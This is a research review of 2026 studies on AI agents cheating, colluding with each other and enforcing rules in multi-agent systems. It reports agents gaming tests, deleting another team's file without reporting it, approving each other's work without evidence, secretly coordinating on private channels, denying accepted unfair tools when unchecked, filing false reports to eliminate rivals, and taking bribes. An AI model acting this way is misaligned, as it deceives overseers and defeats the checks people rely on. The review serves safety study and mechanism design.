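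Checks reduced cheating in the final code. Asking agents to review their own work lowered the cheating rate for every model, although most still cheated sometimes. Separate verifiers blocked most cheats but also rejected some genuine solutions. Most verifiers approved more cheats when they knew the code had passed the tests, so a verifier should probably judge the code before seeing the test results.

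### How often current models cheat

At the start of December 2026, the security company Gray Swan published cheating rates for 20 models. Its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* averages, across 25 scenarios, the share of runs in which an agent cheated. The tracker's definition of cheating includes tampering with the scoring, reaching a goal in a way that defeats its purpose, and crossing a boundary that the agent should respect. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes one scenario in which an agent had to free up space in shared file storage. The agent deleted a large file that another team was still using and finished without reporting it.

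| Model | Cheating rate |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 14.1% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | 18.6% |
| Four open-weight models | 16.6% to 44.1% |
| Grok 4.7 | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |

The large differences are probably real, but the order of the leading models is uncertain. Faisal reports a confidence interval of 1.2% to 7.8% for Claude Opus 5.5. Gray Swan repeated each scenario variant five times. If that means about 125 runs per model, GPT-6.2 Astra's 0.8% is about one run. Gray Swan pays for the public tests itself, but it also sells private evaluations to AI developers, so it has some commercial interest in good relations with the companies it ranks.

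Other tests give very different figures. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) found cheating in all of its capability evaluations, according to its report *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* reports that all five models in AISI's cybersecurity tests tried to cheat, with GPT-5.4 doing so at a rate of 14.1%. The evaluator METR found that Claude Opus 4.6 tried to cheat in about 80% of attempts on an early version of another test, according to MIRI's *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (2026).

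Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated in Vaid's or Ozer and colleagues' experiments, but it did in some of Gray Swan's scenarios. GPT-5.6 Sol cheated every time in Ozer and colleagues' tests, while its successor, GPT-6.2 Sol, had one of the lowest cheating rates on the tracker. The newer model may be more honest, or the scenarios may elicit less cheating from it. We could tell which only by running both models on both sets of tasks.

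Anyone choosing agents for a team would also need to know how each model behaves after a teammate has cheated. Tested only by itself, gpt-5.6-luna would have seemed fairly trustworthy, because it cheated 7% of the time. In a team, it cheated 44% of the time when the shared record contained no accepted cheat and 96% of the time when it contained one.

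## Experiments on collusion between AI agents

Two agents that check each other's work may both earn more by approving everything. People who rolled dice in pairs lied far more often when both gained from the lie. AI agents can drift into similar behaviour even if neither is dishonest or has been told to cheat.

Shi, Zhang and Yang showed this in 2026 with a simple game. Two agents work together for ten rounds. In each round, each agent completes a task, such as checking code for bugs, and then accepts or rejects the other's work. The rule allows an agent to accept only after receiving the other's complete work log. But a log typically has 3,000 to 17,000 characters and the agents can send each other only about 1,000, so an agent that follows the rule has to reject every time.

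Luo, Fu and colleagues (2026) report in *PROVE* that when Shi and colleagues tested ten models, the agents in 93.6% of the games began accepting each other's work without the log.

### How accurate feedback teaches agents to break the rule

After each round, an agent learns whether its verdict matched the true quality of the other agent's work, and earns 10 points if it did. Qwen3.6-27B, the open model that Luo and colleagues studied most closely, gets about 87% of its tasks right. An agent that judges the work without seeing the log can therefore expect 8.7 points if it accepts and 1.3 if it rejects.

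The feedback accurately reflects whether the work was good, but the rule is about whether the agent has seen the evidence. The conflict gets worse as agents become more capable, because their work is right more often and so more of the rejections that follow the rule count as mistakes.

Fining agents for accepting bad work doesn't solve this. Suppose a correct verdict earns 1 point, a wrong one loses 1, and accepting faulty work loses an extra λ points. If the work is right with probability p, accepting without evidence still pays better unless

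λ > (4p − 2)/(1 − p)

At p = 0.87, the extra fine has to be more than about 11 points. At p = 0.99, it has to be 196.

The agents seem to persuade themselves to break the rule. After each round they write a private note, which they can read in later rounds. Of 100 Qwen3.6 agents in Shi and colleagues' data, 98 wrote a note relaxing the rule before they first accepted work without the log. Agents that had been rejecting such work accepted it in the next round 64% of the time after writing a note that relaxed the rule, compared with 11% after other notes.

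Models with similar skill behaved very differently, so incentives don't explain everything. On ten sets of tasks, both Gemini 3.7 Flash agents accepted without the log in 85% of rounds, while Gemma 4 31B agents did so in only 14%. Gemma did slightly better at the tasks.

In Luo and colleagues' own games with Qwen3.6-27B, agents accepted work without the log in 72.5% of verdicts. About 14% of the work they accepted was faulty, compared with about 13% of all the work, so an approval gave the user almost no information about quality.

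### Training agents to wait for the evidence

Luo and colleagues left the game and its feedback unchanged, but trained Qwen3.6-27B with a separate reward that depends on whether the log arrived:

| | Accept | Reject |
|---|---|---|
| Full log arrived, work is correct | +1 | −1 |
| Full log arrived, work is faulty | −1 | +1 |
| Full log did not arrive | −1 | 0 |

Accepting without the log is now the worse choice, no matter how good the other agent is. Rejecting everything isn't the best strategy either, because in some training games the agents could send the whole log and earn a point for judging it correctly.

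The training rewarded each step for what it influenced. A private note, for example, got the reward for the agent's next verdict. The researchers compared each step with the same step in other games on the same tasks, so a correct rejection got credit even in a game that otherwise went badly. They also rewarded agents for doing their own tasks correctly. After four rounds of training, task success was 86.7% with this reward and 80.8% without it.

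After 192 training games, the share of rounds in which both agents accepted without the log fell from 65% to 1% on new sets of tasks. Task success hardly changed, going from 87.0% to 86.5%. The result held when the researchers reworded the rule or changed the message limit. The trained agents were told more often that their rejections were wrong, because they rejected more. They wrote fewer notes relaxing the rule and acted on 9% of them, down from 72% before training.

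A trained agent also followed the rule when its partner was untrained, accepting without the log in 8.5% of verdicts. The untrained partner accepted without the log in 69%, about as often as before, so it didn't learn from the trained agent's example.

The main limitation is that training and testing used only one game and one kind of rule. The method needs a program that can check whether the evidence arrived, which is possible for a log but not for a judgement such as whether contact in basketball was a foul. Even when agents could send the whole log, the trained ones accepted without an exact copy in 33% of verdicts, down from 47.5%. Most of these acceptances followed a nearly complete or reformatted log, but the rest made up about 12% of all verdicts.

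Obedience also has a drawback in this game. Since the logs can't get through, two perfectly obedient agents reject all work, including the 87% that is correct. A person given this rule would probably complain that nobody could follow it, but the agents have no one to report the problem to.

### An agreement or a habit?

Two agents that approve each other's work without evidence usually haven't made a deal, even if it looks as if they have. Cahyono (2026), in *Sticky Collusion*, ran a version of the same game with three models and saved 45 games at the point where both agents had accepted twice without the log. In nine games, the agents had explicitly agreed to do this. In one of these, a Gemini agent wrote "let's agree to accept if our conclusions seem reasonable". In the other 36, the agents had relaxed the rule without agreeing to.

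Cahyono then resumed each saved game with one thing changed. The table shows how often both agents went on accepting without the log.

| Change | GPT-6-Luna | DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 83% | 100% | 100% |
| A notice that rewards have stopped | 56% | 100% | 97% |
| An unexplained 10-point penalty for accepting without the log | 66% | 100% | 98% |
| The same penalty with a message naming the breach | 19% | 82% | 86% |
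| Rewards stopped and both memories wiped | 0% | 0% | 0% |

With the 10-point penalty, accepting without the log could at best break even, yet most agents kept doing it. They were evidently not recalculating which choice would score best in each round.

Replacing one agent gives a better test of whether the agents had a deal. If an agent accepts only because its partner accepts in return, it should stop when a new partner keeps rejecting. Cahyono wiped one agent's memory and stopped the rewards. The agent without a memory always rejected, but its partner still accepted in 73% of verdicts with GPT-6-Luna, 99% with DeepSeek and 56% with Gemini. These agents seem to have learned that a summary is good enough evidence, whoever sends it.

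The colluding agents also weren't determined to protect each other. When Cahyono let the agents send complete logs and planted faulty work, agents that had been colluding accepted the faulty work in only 2 of 135 cases. However, the game offered no reward for accepting it, so the result doesn't show whether they would cover for a partner if they were rewarded for doing so.

Making the rule possible to follow may be enough if agents only have a habit of accepting summaries, as it was here, but agents that have a deal may find another way to keep it. Replacing one agent is a poor remedy even for a habit. While the rewards continued, joint acceptance returned within five rounds in 69 of 90 games where the newcomer was a different model. It appeared that quickly in 38 of 90 games where both agents, with the same mix of models, started afresh. Using different models reduces the risk of shared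 blind spots, but it didn't stop this behaviour from returning.

### Price collusion

Economists face a similar problem with prices. Sellers can keep prices above the competitive level by agreement, or because each has learned that undercutting the others is unprofitable. In 2024, Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer found that language models setting prices also collude, and that innocuous phrases in the prompt affect how much they collude.

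More recent work suggests that whether agents collude depends on who is competing. According to Cahyono's review, Keppo and colleagues found in 2026 that collusion survives when the language models differ in size, but not when they compete with simpler learning algorithms. Adding sellers reduces collusion, though not steadily. *Institutional AI*, the paper on simulated markets, found that telling agents not to collude did not reliably stop them, but enforcing the rule worked.

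High prices alone are weak evidence that agents have agreed to collude. Cahyono also tried a pricing game but couldn't use the results, because new agents with no shared history didn't price competitively either.

### What agents do with a private channel

Researchers can test for collusion by reading agents' messages to each other or by measuring who benefits from their actions. *COLOSSEUM* (Nakamura, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) did both. Its agents divided up things such as software tasks, hospital supplies or meeting times, and were meant to do so for the benefit of the whole team.

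The measure of actions is based on regret, which is how much more an agent could have earned if it alone had chosen differently. If two agents suspected of colluding have an average regret of 1 and the rest of the team averages 3, the pair has an advantage of 2. For messages, a language model rated the conversation from 0 (no evidence of collusion) to 5 (clear collusion).

In the main experiment, the researchers gave two randomly chosen agents a private channel without telling them to collude or hinting that they should. Across 19 models, the average rating for collusive talk rose by 0.51 points, a statistically clear increase. The pair's average advantage rose by 0.31, but the 95% confidence interval ran from −0.52 to 1.19, so the channel may have had no effect on who benefited.

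Nakamura and colleagues also report that 11 of the 19 models showed some increase in advantage. The chance of at least 11 increases would be about 32% even if the channel had no effect. GPT-4.1-mini showed a significant increase in further testing, but the researchers had chosen it for that testing because its first result was high.

Even the increase in collusive talk may be partly innocent. One agent used the private channel to suggest that they avoid duplicating tasks, as a good teammate would. On one of the judge's scales, a score of 2 means mild coordination that could be normal cooperation. The private channel also gave the pair more opportunity to communicate, and the experiment can't separate this from the effect of secrecy.

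The two measures can also differ when agents do intend to collude. Some agents that the researchers told to favour their own pair planned to do so but then chose actions that didn't help the pair. A monitor that looks only at results would miss the attempt, while one that reads only messages would overestimate the harm. A monitor that reads only messages would also miss a pair that gains an advantage but whose messages look innocent.

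Making private deals public worked well against agents instructed to collude. In 40 paired runs with GPT-5.4-mini, another model read the private channel and posted any deals it found where the whole team could see them. The colluding pair's average advantage fell from 3.80 to 0.42. This method requires access to the private channel, which agents with different owners may not allow.

### Offering agents an unfair advantage

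Habit is a less convincing explanation when an agent knowingly accepts a secret advantage. In *Voluntary Collusion with Secret Tools in Competing LLM Agents*, Zeng and Rudzicz (2026) offered agents in four-player games a tool to share with one other player, either a private channel between them or secret strategic hints for both. They told the agents that the tool was secret and unfair to the other players. Agents could refuse without a penalty, and the tool worked only if the chosen partner also agreed.

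Ten of the twelve models accepted both tools at least 98% of the time. The other two, Qwen2.5-72B and Claude Sonnet 4.5, always refused when the offer mentioned unfairness but often accepted when it didn't. With the neutral wording, Claude accepted the channel every time and the hints 49% of the time. Both models accepted harmless tools less often under the same wording, so they weren't just agreeing to everything.

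Four newer models responded more strongly to the word "unfair", but most of their refusals also disappeared with neutral wording:

| Model | Channel, described as unfair | Channel, neutral wording | Hints, described as unfair | Hints, neutral wording |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 6% | 100% | 68% | 100% |
| GPT-5.5 | 10% | 100% | 28% | 100% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0% | 100% | 0% | 56% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 100% | 100% | 0% | 100% |

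The neutral wording is probably the more realistic test, because a real conspirator has no reason to call an offer unfair. Accepting a neutrally worded offer is also weaker evidence of bad intent, since an agent may not realise that a private channel is against the spirit of the game.

Even accepting an openly unfair tool can be ambiguous. The offer appeared to come from the game's designer, so an agent might reasonably treat it as part of the game. When Zeng and Rudzicz removed the reference to the designer, GPT-4.1's acceptance of the channel fell from 100% to 52%, but most models' answers barely changed. Raising ethical concerns in the offer reduced acceptance much more, to 16% or less in all the larger models.

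In one of the games, players lie about their cards and only the next player can challenge them. Among four small open models, colluding players' challenge rate fell from 98% to 31% once they had the private channel, and their average score rose from about 10 to 32 points a game. About 74% of their private messages contained a promise not to challenge. This is much closer to a deliberate deal than anything in the verification game.

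After the four newer models accepted a tool under neutral wording, Zeng and Rudzicz also asked them whether they had accepted it. For most of these models, the answer was reliable mainly when somebody could check it. The agents denied accepting the tool in 2 of 228 cases when they knew that the observer could check the record, and in 70 of 228 when the observer could see only their report. Claude Sonnet 5 accounted for 48 of those 70 denials and Claude Opus 5 for none. Sonnet 5 often denied accepting fair tools as well, so its denials weren't only about hiding collusion.

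### Rings of reviewers

When many agents check each other's work, a few of them can form a ring and approve whatever its members produce. *When Reviews Gate Access* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) simulates this for academic conferences where authors also review their competitors' papers. Four reviewers score each paper, and the best 27% get in. Ring members give each other the top score.

If the conference assigns reviewers at random, the ring's success depends on how often its members happen to review each other. With R reviewers per paper, m allies and A people in the pool, a paper gets on average

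E = Rm/(A − 1)

allies among its reviewers. An author in a ring of 20 has 19 allies. In a pool of 100, the chance that at least one of them reviews a given paper is about 58%. In a pool of 10,000, it is less than 1%.

But large conferences often let reviewers bid for the papers they want to review, and allies can bid for each other's. The table shows the share of a ring's papers that got in because of an ally's score, in a pool of 10,000.

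| How the conference assigns reviewers | Ring of 5 | Ring of 20 |
|---|---|---|
| At random | 0.06% | 0.24% |
| Grants 10% of allies' bids | 11.2% | 42.7% |
| Grants 30% of allies' bids | 29.2% | 71.0% |

When verifiers can bid for work, a larger pool no longer helps. A system of AI agents should therefore assign verifiers at random rather than let them choose whose work they check. It should also treat all of one owner's agents as possible allies, since an owner with 20 copies of a model has a colluding ring of 20 without any agreement among the copies. The same arithmetic applies to coalitions that try to capture a jury.

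In a pool of 100, members of a collusion ring gained the most when the ring had about 35 members, who got 84% more papers accepted than they would have without it. The harm to everyone else kept growing with the size of the ring. The total value of the accepted papers fell by 0.5% with a ring of 10, 14.8% with a ring of 50 and 41.2% with a ring of 90.

Limiting alliances reduced the harm from collusion more than detection did. Li and colleagues let agents choose their own allies, and gave pairs that repeatedly boosted each other a 30% chance of being caught. In a pool of 100 with no limit on alliances, this reduced the average number of allies from 74 to about 50, but the loss of value fell only from 40% to 35%. Limiting each agent to five allies reduced the loss to 0.6%. Although a real conference can't easily limit secret alliances, it can limit how often the same two people review each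 other.

Rings also give reviewers more reason to mark down outsiders. Suppose an unfairly low score gets one paper rejected, and its place goes to one of 70 other rejected papers at random. A reviewer acting alone with one paper among those 70 has a 1 in 70 chance of benefiting. If five reviewers in a ring each have one, the chance that one of them benefits is 5 in 70, for the same risk of being caught.

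Language models went further than this incentive explains. Li and colleagues replaced the simple simulated reviewers with DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, in a pool of 50 with two rings of five. Ring members marked down rivals' papers in 75% of the cases where they could, compared with 12% for other reviewers. When ring members were told to care only about their own papers, the rate fell only to 39%. Under the same instruction, the gap was smaller for Qwen3.7-Flash, at 26% for ring members and 15% for others.

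The prompt still told these agents that they belonged to an alliance, which they may have taken as a hint about how to behave. Either way, the ring changed how they treated outsiders, even when hurting outsiders no longer served the ring's goal. In a group without a referee, such agents would be unreliable witnesses because they would overlook their allies' breaches and might also falsely report everyone else.

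## Simulations of peer reporting and sanctions among AI agents

An agent can abuse a reporting system on its own. In Ye and Steinhardt's simulations, half of the agents are bad and a report can get an agent removed. When every report succeeds, reports often don't remove the bad agents faster than the good ones.

### Adverts, chatbots and fish

In the social media environment, 16 to 64 agents each advertise a product. Every round, 64 simulated users vote for the post they like best, and an agent's reward is its number of votes. The rules come from Meta's advertising policies and forbid deceptive claims, among other things. In the chatbot environment, agents meet in random pairs and answer the same request. Five simulated users choose between the two answers, and the agent with more votes gets a point. In the fishery, 4 to 20 agents share a lake, and each keeps what it catches. The rules require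 sustainable fishing and honest reporting of catches. If the agents catch too many fish, the fish die out and nobody earns anything more.

Ye and Steinhardt made bad agents in two ways. They trained some on examples of bad advice and insecure code, unrelated to adverts or fish. These agents were told to follow the rules, like all the others, but broke them far more often than agents trained on good advice and secure code. The other bad agents were given a hostile prompt. The mildest version told them to win at all costs, a stronger one hinted that they could use the rules to get rid of competitors, and the strongest explicitly told them to get rid of competitors by reporting them.

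The researchers also told all agents in their prompts that reporting violations was everyone's responsibility. In the chatbot environment, agents in early trials rarely reported even obvious violations, so the researchers added a reminder to consider reporting. The simulations therefore provide little evidence about how often agents would report each other without encouragement.

### Why the fishery was different

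With the simplest mechanism, the agents trained on bad advice ruined enforcement in the social media and chatbot environments by filing many false reports. Good agents disappeared nearly as fast as bad ones. One bad agent wrote that it would report a direct competitor because "it's always good to eliminate competition". Nobody had trained these agents to abuse reports or suggested that they do so.

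In the fishery, the same kind of agent mostly filed accurate reports. Ye and Steinhardt explain this by what each agent gains from a removal. An advertiser benefits from losing any competitor, honest or not, because either could attract its users. In the fishery, the benefit depends much more on which agent is removed. The lake can replace at most about 225 fish a round, or about 11 for each of 20 agents. An agent that takes the maximum of 100 uses up nearly half of what the lake can replace, so removing it helps the others far more than removing an agent that takes 11, and even a selfish agent has a good reason to report accurately.

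This protection works only if agents respond to their incentives. When the bad agents were prompted to win at all costs, the fishery did worse than the other two environments. These agents reported others indiscriminately, and false reports eliminated most of the population within three rounds. A designer who aligns incentives with honest reporting may therefore still need a defence against agents that ignore those incentives and file false reports.

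Agents based on GPT-OSS-120B filed false reports much as those based on Qwen3 did. In the social media environment, bad agents filed more false reports after more of the harmful training. The number of competitors made no clear difference. Ye and Steinhardt suggest that abuse may be advantageous whenever it is possible, or that these models weren't sophisticated enough to adjust to the level of competition.

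### Five ways to handle a report

Ye and Steinhardt compared five mechanisms:

- **Naive** removes anyone whom another agent reports.
- **Checked** asks a verifier, a small language model that reads the accused agent's visible actions from the last three rounds. It removes the accused only if the verifier finds a clear violation.
- **Backfire** works like Checked, but also removes the reporter if the verifier rejects the report.
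- **RepVote** gives each agent a reputation based on how many of its past reports the verifier upheld. It consults the verifier only when the combined reputation behind the reports against an agent is high enough.
- **EscRepVote** is the same, except that each further false report damages the reporter's reputation more than the one before.

The table gives each mechanism's score, which is roughly how many times faster it removed agents that broke the rules than agents that didn't. A score of 1 is no better than chance. "Trained" means the bad agents were trained on bad advice and insecure code, and "told" means their prompt told them to abuse reports.

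| Mechanism | Social media, trained | Chatbots, trained | Fishery, trained | Social media, told | Chatbots, told | Fishery, told |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Naive | 1.33 | 1.10 | 3.14 | 0.91 | 0.74 | 0.92 |
| Checked | 1.89 | 1.89 | 3.76 | 1.34 | 1.36 | 0.92 |
| Backfire | 1.95 | 0.72 | 4.23 | 3.00 | 6.83 | 2.45 |
| RepVote | 2.30 | 1.41 | 7.65 | 1.63 | 1.62 | 1.56 |
| EscRepVote | 2.76 | 2.39 | 4.47 | 1.94 | 1.83 | 2.23 |

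Even a verifier that was cheap to run helped in almost every setting. Under Checked, a false reporter loses nothing when the verifier rejects a report and can try again in the next round. Backfire penalizes the reporter when a report is rejected. It worked extremely well against agents instructed to file false reports, because their own reports kept getting them removed.

But against the trained agents in the chatbot environment, Backfire did worse than chance. It treats an honest mistake like a deliberate lie, and it punishes honest reporters when the verifier is wrong. If the verifier wrongly rejects 10% of accurate reports, a good agent that files ten of them has only a 35% chance of surviving, while an agent that breaks the rules and never reports anyone avoids this risk. Harsh penalties cause the same problem in any community where honest errors are common.

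EscRepVote never removes an agent for a false report and only reduces the weight of that agent's later reports. It came first or second in 11 of the 12 combinations of environment and type of bad agent, and its lowest score was 1.77. It also used less of the verifier's time than Checked in eight of the 12. A designer who doesn't know what kind of bad agent to expect would probably choose it over Backfire.

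The smaller differences in the table are not reliable. Ye and Steinhardt ran each combination eight times. When they ran EscRepVote another four times with the same settings, its score against trained agents in the social media environment was 3.40 instead of 2.76. The scores also measure only which agents a mechanism removes, not whether the threat of removal makes the remaining agents behave better.

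### How the reputation formulas work

Let v be the number of an agent's reports that the verifier has upheld, and f the number it has rejected. The agent's reputation is

(α + v)/(α + β + v + penalty)

where the penalty depends on f. Ye and Steinhardt set α = 2 and β = 1, so a new agent starts at 2/3, as if it had already filed two valid reports and one false one. The verifier looks at an accused agent once the reputations behind the reports against it add up to at least 2/3. One report from a newcomer is therefore enough.

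If an agent has three valid reports and three false ones, equal weighting gives a penalty of f, the number of false reports, which is 3. A heavier version multiplies f by a factor k, here 3, for a penalty of 9. In the escalating version, the three false reports add 3, 6 and 9, for a penalty of 18.

| Weight of false reports | Reputation | Reports this agent needs to trigger a check | False reports possible in 100 without falling below 2/3 |
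|---|---|---|---|
| Equal (RepVote) | 5/9 = 0.56 | 2 | 33 |
| Three times heavier | 5/15 = 0.33 | 2 | 14 |
| Escalating (EscRepVote) | 5/24 = 0.21 | 4 | 5 |

The last column shows why escalation matters. An agent can build up credit by filing accurate reports about easy targets, then use it to offset false reports against its rivals. With equal weights, it can do this indefinitely as long as no more than a third of its reports are false. The heavier version, which Ye and Steinhardt analysed but didn't test in the simulations, lowers the limit to a seventh. With escalating penalties there is no safe proportion, because the number of valid reports needed to offset false ones grows with the square of the number of false ones.

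But this also penalizes honest agents for their mistakes. An agent that is wrong 5% of the time has a reputation of about 0.68 after 100 reports, slightly above where it started. After 1,000 reports its reputation has fallen to 0.20, even though the agent is as reliable as before. With equal weights it would have reached 0.95. This hardly matters in a game of fifteen rounds, but a system meant to run for years would have to let old mistakes expire or count them relative to the number of reports.

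### Who controls the verifier?

In four of the five mechanisms, agents detect breaches but a central verifier decides whether they happened, and in all five the platform carries out the removal. Even EscRepVote therefore has a referee, although the referee acts only when enough credible agents ask it to. Agents' reputations in EscRepVote also depend entirely on the verifier, since no other evidence shows whether a report was true. Ye and Steinhardt didn't let agents attack the verifier, for example with reports written to mislead it.

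A group could replace the verifier with a jury of randomly chosen agents, but a coalition can gain control of the jury. The table shows how often one owner's agents would be a majority of the jury, given their share of a large population and assuming they all vote the same way.

| Owner's share of agents | Jury of 5 | Jury of 15 |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 6% | 0.4% |
| 40% | 32% | 21% |
| 50% | 50% | 50% |
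| 60% | 68% | 79% |

Larger juries protect well against small coalitions but make things worse once a coalition has more than half of the agents. If the bad agents in Ye and Steinhardt's simulations voted together, a jury of any size would be no better than a coin toss.

An outsider can also capture an enforcer by paying it. In *When Transparency Backfires* (Baltaji and Varshney, 2026), AI agents played 4,320 repeated public goods games. In each round, five players get 10 points each and choose how much to contribute to a common pool. The pool grows, and everyone gets an equal share, including those who contributed nothing. In one version, a player who contributes a point gets back only half a point, but the group as a whole gets 2.5. One player, the leader, can fine the others. In some games, the others can offer the leader payments with a private note attached.

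Leaders running GPT-5.6 Luna imposed smaller fines on free riders who offered them bribes, even when their instructions put the group's earnings first. Leaders could accept a bribe and still fine the sender, so the rules did not require this leniency. Players running Claude Haiku 5.5 rarely offered bribes, but their leaders set fines so badly that the fines used up much of the group's gains from cooperation.

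Even an honest leader's fines can leave a group worse off than having no enforcer, because the points the leader takes away go to nobody. When each contributed point returns 2.5 points to the group, a one-point fine is worthwhile only if it raises contributions by more than about 0.67 points. When each contributed point returns 1.5, the fine has to raise contributions by more than 2 points.

Baltaji and Varshney also tried publishing everyone's contributions, their offers to the leader, the leader's decisions and the fines, which had mixed effects on contributions. When one player always contributed nothing and offered the leader a minimal bribe, publication significantly reduced the group's earnings. The other players may have concluded that contributing was pointless because they could see the cheating but couldn't replace the leader. Publishing an enforcer's record is probably most useful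 when somebody can act on it.

### A dishonest host

The party that runs the platform may be dishonest. Hyland-Wood, Robinson and Ewin (2026), in *Guardrails Between Agents*, tested this possibility in a simulated town of ten agents, all running a Grok model. The agents could work, talk and vote, but they could also punch, intimidate or steal from each other and set fire to buildings. The researchers divided the agents among three organisations. In one arrangement, one organisation hosted the town, and its software blocked crimes, kept the only log and judged every report.

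In five runs with an honest host, nobody committed a crime. In five other runs, the host allowed its own agents' crimes, deleted them from the log and regularly filed false reports against the other organisations' agents. Its agents committed 71 crimes. The victims and witnesses filed 42 complaints, and the host upheld none of them. It upheld all 55 of its own false reports, and each led to a sanction against an innocent agent.

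In the alternative arrangement, each organisation kept a copy of a record in which every action carried its author's digital signature. An action took effect only if all the organisations other than the author's accepted it. The accused agent's organisation took no part in deciding whether a report was proven. The same host tried the same tricks in five runs, but no crime took place and no innocent agent received a sanction.

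These numbers are less impressive than they look, because the researchers scripted the host's cheating and the rules of each arrangement largely determined the outcome. Hyland-Wood and colleagues treat the results as checks that the experiment worked. They also designed the record system, though they registered their plans beforehand and published their data. The experiment shows clearly how a central host can abuse its position, but it is much weaker evidence that the alternative is secure, because only one organisation cheated and the agents could not attack the record itself. A rule that requires everyone else's approval also seems to let each organisation veto its rivals' lawful actions, but the cheating organisation never did this.

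The agents' responses to the dishonest host were not scripted. Complaints from the two honest organisations rose from three on the first day to 24 on the second, while crimes against them rose from 11 to 21. The researchers had expected the victims to stop reporting once their complaints achieved nothing, or to retaliate, but the victims kept reporting and hardly ever tried to attack the host's agents. Nobody proposed removing one of those agents. People who lose faith in an institution often leave it or try to change it, but a designer can't count on agents like these to do so. Two simulated days may have been too short for them to organise.

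### Agents that ignore sanctions

In earlier experiments in the same town, Hyland-Wood and colleagues tested whether sanctions deter crime, using an honest program to judge every report. In one version, a report succeeded only some of the time, at rates based on how often police in New South Wales act on each kind of crime. In the other, the signed record proved every report of a crime that had happened.

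When agents could report from anywhere in town, the record raised the share of reports that succeeded from 42% to 92%. There were 118 crimes with the record and 154 without it. The run with the record had fewer crimes in four of the five pairs, but if the record had no effect, that would still happen in at least four pairs about 19% of the time.

One agent, called Anchor, committed 86% of these crimes and received 54 of the 57 sanctions. Sanctioned agents typically committed another crime one simulated hour later. Anchor's profile included an instruction to create conflict, and the agent treated being reported as more conflict. Taking points from an agent is unlikely to deter it if it has been instructed to pursue something else.

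Committing crimes also made sense under the town's rules. An agent gained 80 points of influence by intimidating someone, which raised its pay, and lost 210 points if a report against it was proven. Agents reported about a third of crimes, so the expected penalty was about 69 points with the record, which made proof certain, and 34 without it. In the reporting inequality, F was high enough but p was too low. For the expected penalty to match the gain from intimidation, agents would have had to report 38% of crimes with the record and about 78% without it.

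The other nine agents may have responded better. In an experiment where agents could report only at the police station, these nine committed 39 crimes when there were no sanctions, 18 when reports might succeed and 9 when the record guaranteed that reports would succeed. Agents filed only 11 reports in the last condition, so the nine can't have learned much from seeing sanctions, but they had read a prompt saying that a reported crime was always proven. The prompt may have mattered more than the sanctions themselves, although the numbers are small and a few runs could account for them.

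Reporting was also risky. In that experiment, offenders committed 61 crimes against agents that had reported them, and in the later one they committed 32. Ye and Steinhardt's platform doesn't tell agents who reported them, which makes revenge harder. But secrecy also makes it harder for an accused agent to contest a report, for example by pointing out that the reporter is a rival.

Sanctions that don't deter an agent can still limit the damage it does. *Deliberative Curation* (2026), a proposal for knowledge bases that AI agents maintain together, adopts Ostrom's graduated sanctions, which start with warnings and escalate to limits on how often an agent can act, then suspension, then a ban. An agent without memory won't learn from a warning, but a limit on its activity still slows it down. The proposal also lets agents and their operators look up the agents' current sanctions, so an agent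 can find a warning it has forgotten. The warning may also reach an operator who can change the agent's instructions.

Blocking a harmful action beforehand doesn't depend on the agent's motives. In Hyland-Wood and colleagues' town, software that refused every attempted crime blocked all 124 attempts across eight runs. The method's limits appeared in a run where the software allowed a small number of each crime. After the agents had used up their allowance of intimidation, they turned to punching. A designer has to anticipate every harmful action, and a program can recognise a punch more easily than a misleading message.

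### Who is willing to punish?

*Formal Mechanisms for Market Stability in Self-Interested Agent Societies* (2026) compares several arrangements in a simulated market of 18 agents. In one, an agent can give up 1 point to anonymously take 3 points from any other agent. In another, an agent gives up 1 point to bring a complaint before a court, which checks it against a public ledger. A guilty agent loses 5 points and the victim gets 3. If the court rejects the complaint, the agent that filed it loses another 2 points.

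A victim gains 2 points if its complaint succeeds and loses 3 if it fails, so complaining is worthwhile only if the chance of success is above 60%. This discourages invented complaints without removing honest agents that make a mistake. But a bystander gets no compensation and would lose a point even if it won. The court relies on victims to complain, so breaches that harm everyone slightly may go unreported. According to Hyland-Wood and colleagues' summary, a mediator that guaranteed both sides of a trade did better than either the court or private punishment.

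Language models have also differed widely in how they use punishment. In 2025, Piedrahita and colleagues studied public goods games in which players could join an institution that imposed sanctions. Reasoning models often stayed out of it and contributed little, whereas some models without reasoning training joined and cooperated. Vallinder and Hughes tested even older models in a game about giving, where agents could spend resources to punish each other. Claude 3.5 Sonnet punished sparingly and did somewhat better as a result, while Gemini 1.5 Flash punished so much that it lost resources. These models are out of date, but the results are a reason not to assume that models that reason better will also be better at enforcing rules.

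Axelrod proposed solving a shortage of punishers with a metanorm, a rule that those who fail to punish are themselves punished. Horiguchi and colleagues tried this with language models in 2024. *In Search of Machine Normativity* (Anagnou and Salge, 2026) reports that the agents could develop a metanorm, but that it sometimes undermined the rule it was meant to protect. In two of ten runs with agents prompted to be very bold and vengeful, nearly all the agents cheated, and they punished anyone who punished cheating. Horiguchi and colleagues thought the agents had come to see such punishment as disruptive. A group willing to punish can evidently enforce bad norms as well as good ones. This would be especially dangerous in teams where cheating already seems normal because a cheat's work was accepted, since a team-mate who warned the others could be punished for it.

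Agents may also be reluctant to vote to remove a member. In *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?* (Rehm, 2026), agents in a simulated fishery wrote their own laws as computer code, tested them and voted on them. When fish were plentiful, the community survived without anyone starving 75% of the time with self-government, compared with 52.5% without it. When there wasn't enough for everyone, agents often proposed laws that would remove some members and then voted them down. The same law passed 8% of the time if a preview immediately named the member to be removed, and 55% of the time if the law put off the removal until a future crisis.

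These removals were responses to scarcity, not punishments for breaking a rule, so agents might vote differently about an offender. Still, the result suggests that a group should agree on its sanctions before it knows who will face them. In Ye and Steinhardt's simplest mechanism, by contrast, one agent can remove another without persuading anyone.

### Whose goals are these?

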